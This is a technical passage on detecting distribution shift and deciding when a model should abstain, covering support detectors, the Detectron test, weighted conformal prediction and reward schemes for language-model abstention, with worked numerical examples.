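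But the method needs recordings of an expert in the new environment. For a folding problem, the situations are the intermediate counts, so a recording would be 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which already contains the answers the developer lacks. The method suits driving better, because footage of the road doesn't fully reveal the steering. The guarantee also doesn't account for harm from stopping, which matters if a car stops mid-turn.

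### Detectors of unfamiliar problems

Developers often use a detector separate from the model. A one-class classifier, like the one Fang and colleagues used, flags anything outside the region of the training inputs. It needs no target sample, so it can flag the first long problem it receives. A source-versus-target classifier needs a batch of target problems, but it can also detect when a familiar kind of problem has become much more common.

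Goldwasser and colleagues tested a source-versus-target classifier on handwritten letters. They trained models on eight lower-case letters and tested them on an even mix of lower-case letters and capitals. Abstaining on the inputs that looked most like target inputs led to low error on the answered letters and few abstentions on the source. In another test, half of the inputs were slightly altered copies of a few letters that the model had misclassified. The classifier could detect these copies because there were thousands of them. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from source data alone, failed on them because each copy looked like an ordinary letter.

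SelectiveNet had an error rate of only 0.8% on the capitals. It abstained on 21% of source letters and 46% of the mixed set. If it abstained on lower-case letters at the same rate in both, it must have abstained on about 71% of the capitals and classified nearly all of the other 29% correctly. The network could therefore recognize some capitals without having trained on any.

A source-versus-target classifier can miss unsupported problems if it is too simple. Kalai and Kanade give an example with four points on a circle around the origin. The source contains two opposite points, u and −u, and the target also contains another opposite pair, v and −v. The rules are straight lines through the origin. Such a line always has v and −v on different sides, so it can't separate both of them from u and −u. Yet the labels of u and −u don't determine the label of v. To solve this, Kalai and Kanade first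 divide the inputs by the model's answers. Among the inputs answered "yes", a line can separate the unfamiliar point from the familiar one.

### Testing for harmful shifts

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned the idea behind Rejectron into a test for neural networks and decision trees, called the Detectron. It raises an alarm about a whole sample, as follows:

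1. Train a new classifier to agree with the existing model on the training data but to disagree with it on a small unlabeled sample from the target.
2. Train up to four more, each on the target inputs where no earlier classifier has disagreed.
3. Do the same with fresh samples from the source instead of the target, 100 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the classifiers disagree more on the target sample than on 95% of the source samples.

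Another version compares how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are. The table shows how often this version detected a real shift at a 5% false alarm rate. The last three columns show results for a test based on a source-versus-target classifier.

| Dataset | Detectron, 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | Source-versus-target, 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
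| Photographs collected in a slightly different way | 35% | 56% | 92% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 100% | 100% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Heart disease records from other health systems | 45% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 51% | 98% |

On the photographs, the source-versus-target test did no better than random alarms. An ensemble of ordinary classifiers detected the change in the photographs 33% of the time with 10 inputs and 52% of the time with 20.

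In the k-step example, a developer who records the number of steps doesn't need a test like the Detectron, because a random sample of ten target problems includes a long one 99.9% of the time. The Detectron is more useful when nobody knows which feature has changed.

The test is meant to ignore harmless shifts. If every classifier that fits the training data must give the same answers on the target, the new classifiers cannot disagree with the model there. But a large neural network usually can disagree, because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers to a few new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues found that after too much training, the classifiers disagreed with the model on nearly everything, including samples from the source, so they stop training early. They also warn that the test can miss harmful shifts when the class of models is poorly specified.

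### Unfamiliar problems are not always the ones a model gets wrong

Detecting missing support is different from predicting mistakes. A detector of missing support flags the sum of nine 2s, though the model may well get it right, and accepts the snail-in-the-well problem, though the model may get it wrong.

Suppose people submit 1,000 problems. Of the 500 short ones, 10 are traps like the snail problem. Of the 500 long ones, 400 are plain sums and 100 are bills that have to be worked backwards. The model gets all the traps and bills wrong and everything else right.

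| What the system declines | Problems answered | Wrong answers | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 0 |
| All long problems | 500 | 10 (2%) | 400 |
| Traps and bills only | 890 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect support detector gives the results in the second row. It can't remove the last ten mistakes, because the training data contain the same kind of trap. It also can't keep the 400 sums, because the easy labels don't show that the model gets them right. Someone with labels for a few long problems could find out that sums are safe and let the system answer them.

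Predicting mistakes requires examples of mistakes. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to choose between two explanations of an observation is to compare how likely the observation is under each. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, used this lemma to design abstention rules for covariate shift, and report that the rules consistently beat existing methods on vision and language tasks. For a reasoning model, the two explanations would be that the model gets the problem right or that it gets it wrong. A developer can estimate both likelihoods for short problems from their labels, but has neither likelihood for long problems.

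A system can combine the two approaches by declining unsupported problems and using a predictor of mistakes to screen the rest. If the predictor flagged half of the traps, the system would answer 495 problems and get five wrong.

### What weighted conformal prediction returns

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer sets aside some labeled problems for calibration and gives each a score that is higher when the correct answer is less plausible under the model. For a new problem, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below a cutoff. Without distribution shift, the cutoff for a 90% probability is roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores.

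Under covariate shift, each calibration problem counts in proportion to its importance weight. The new problem also counts, with a score of infinity, because nobody knows its correct answer. Its share of the total weight is

w(new) / (sum of the calibration weights + w(new))

If this share is more than 10%, the 90th percentile is infinite, so the set contains every possible answer.

In the k-step example, a new short problem has a weight of 1/2, the same as each calibration problem. With 1,000 calibration problems, it has about 0.1% of the total weight, and the prediction set is usually small. A long problem has an infinite weight, Q(x)/P(x) = (1/8)/0, so it has 100% of the total weight, and the method returns every possible answer however many short problems the developer adds. The 90% guarantee still holds for long problems, but only because the set contains every answer, so a system that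 reports it is in effect abstaining.

If 1% of the training problems are long, a new long problem has a weight of 50, and the calibration weights add up to about the number of calibration problems. The prediction set can exclude some answers once there are at least 450 calibration problems, and four or five of those would be long.

Estimated weights can also hide missing support. Suppose a source-versus-target classifier never outputs a probability above 99%, so a long problem gets a weight of 99 instead of infinity. With 1,000 short calibration problems whose weights total 500, the long problem's share is 99/(500 + 99), or 17%, and the method still returns every answer. With 10,000, the share falls to 2%, and the method returns a small set based entirely on short problems, even though the added data provide no information about long ones.

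### Whether language models abstain

A language model can abstain by saying so, without a separate detector. Whether it does so at the right time depends partly on how its training rewards it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses m points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above m/(m + 1). With m = 9, this threshold is 90%. With m = 0, it is zero, so answering is never worse than abstaining. Rewarding only correct answers, as Chen and colleagues (2025) do in their reinforcement learning experiments, therefore never favors abstaining.

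In the false-rule experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 7B model often went back to the ordinary rule instead of declining. This is weak evidence about abstention, because the task was to answer under the new rule, and a model that is confident in its reading of a problem has no reason to decline. Heng and Soh show that an added rule can improve abstention, but they don't show that language models abstain when they should.

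Penalizing wrong answers doesn't ensure that a model will decline hard problems if all its training problems are easy. Suppose a model gets 98% of short problems right, earning one point for each right answer and losing m = 9 points for each wrong one. If it always answers, it earns 0.98 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.8 points per training problem. It would earn the same if it declined every problem longer than four steps, because training contains none. The easy labels therefore don't determine whether the model will decline long problems, just as they don't determine the answers to them.

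The developer can add long problems to the training data with "I don't know" as the desired response. This requires no expert, since nobody has to solve the problems. But it teaches the model to detect unsupported problems, so the model will also decline long problems that are easy, such as the sum of nine 2s.

To let the model answer the long problems it can solve, the developer has to check its confidence against expert labels. Suppose experts label 100 randomly chosen long problems, and the model's confidence in its answer is at least 90% on 40 of them. If 38 of those 40 answers are right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such problems is roughly 83% to 99%. That supports letting the model answer long problems when its confidence is this high, as long as people keep submitting the same mix of long problems.
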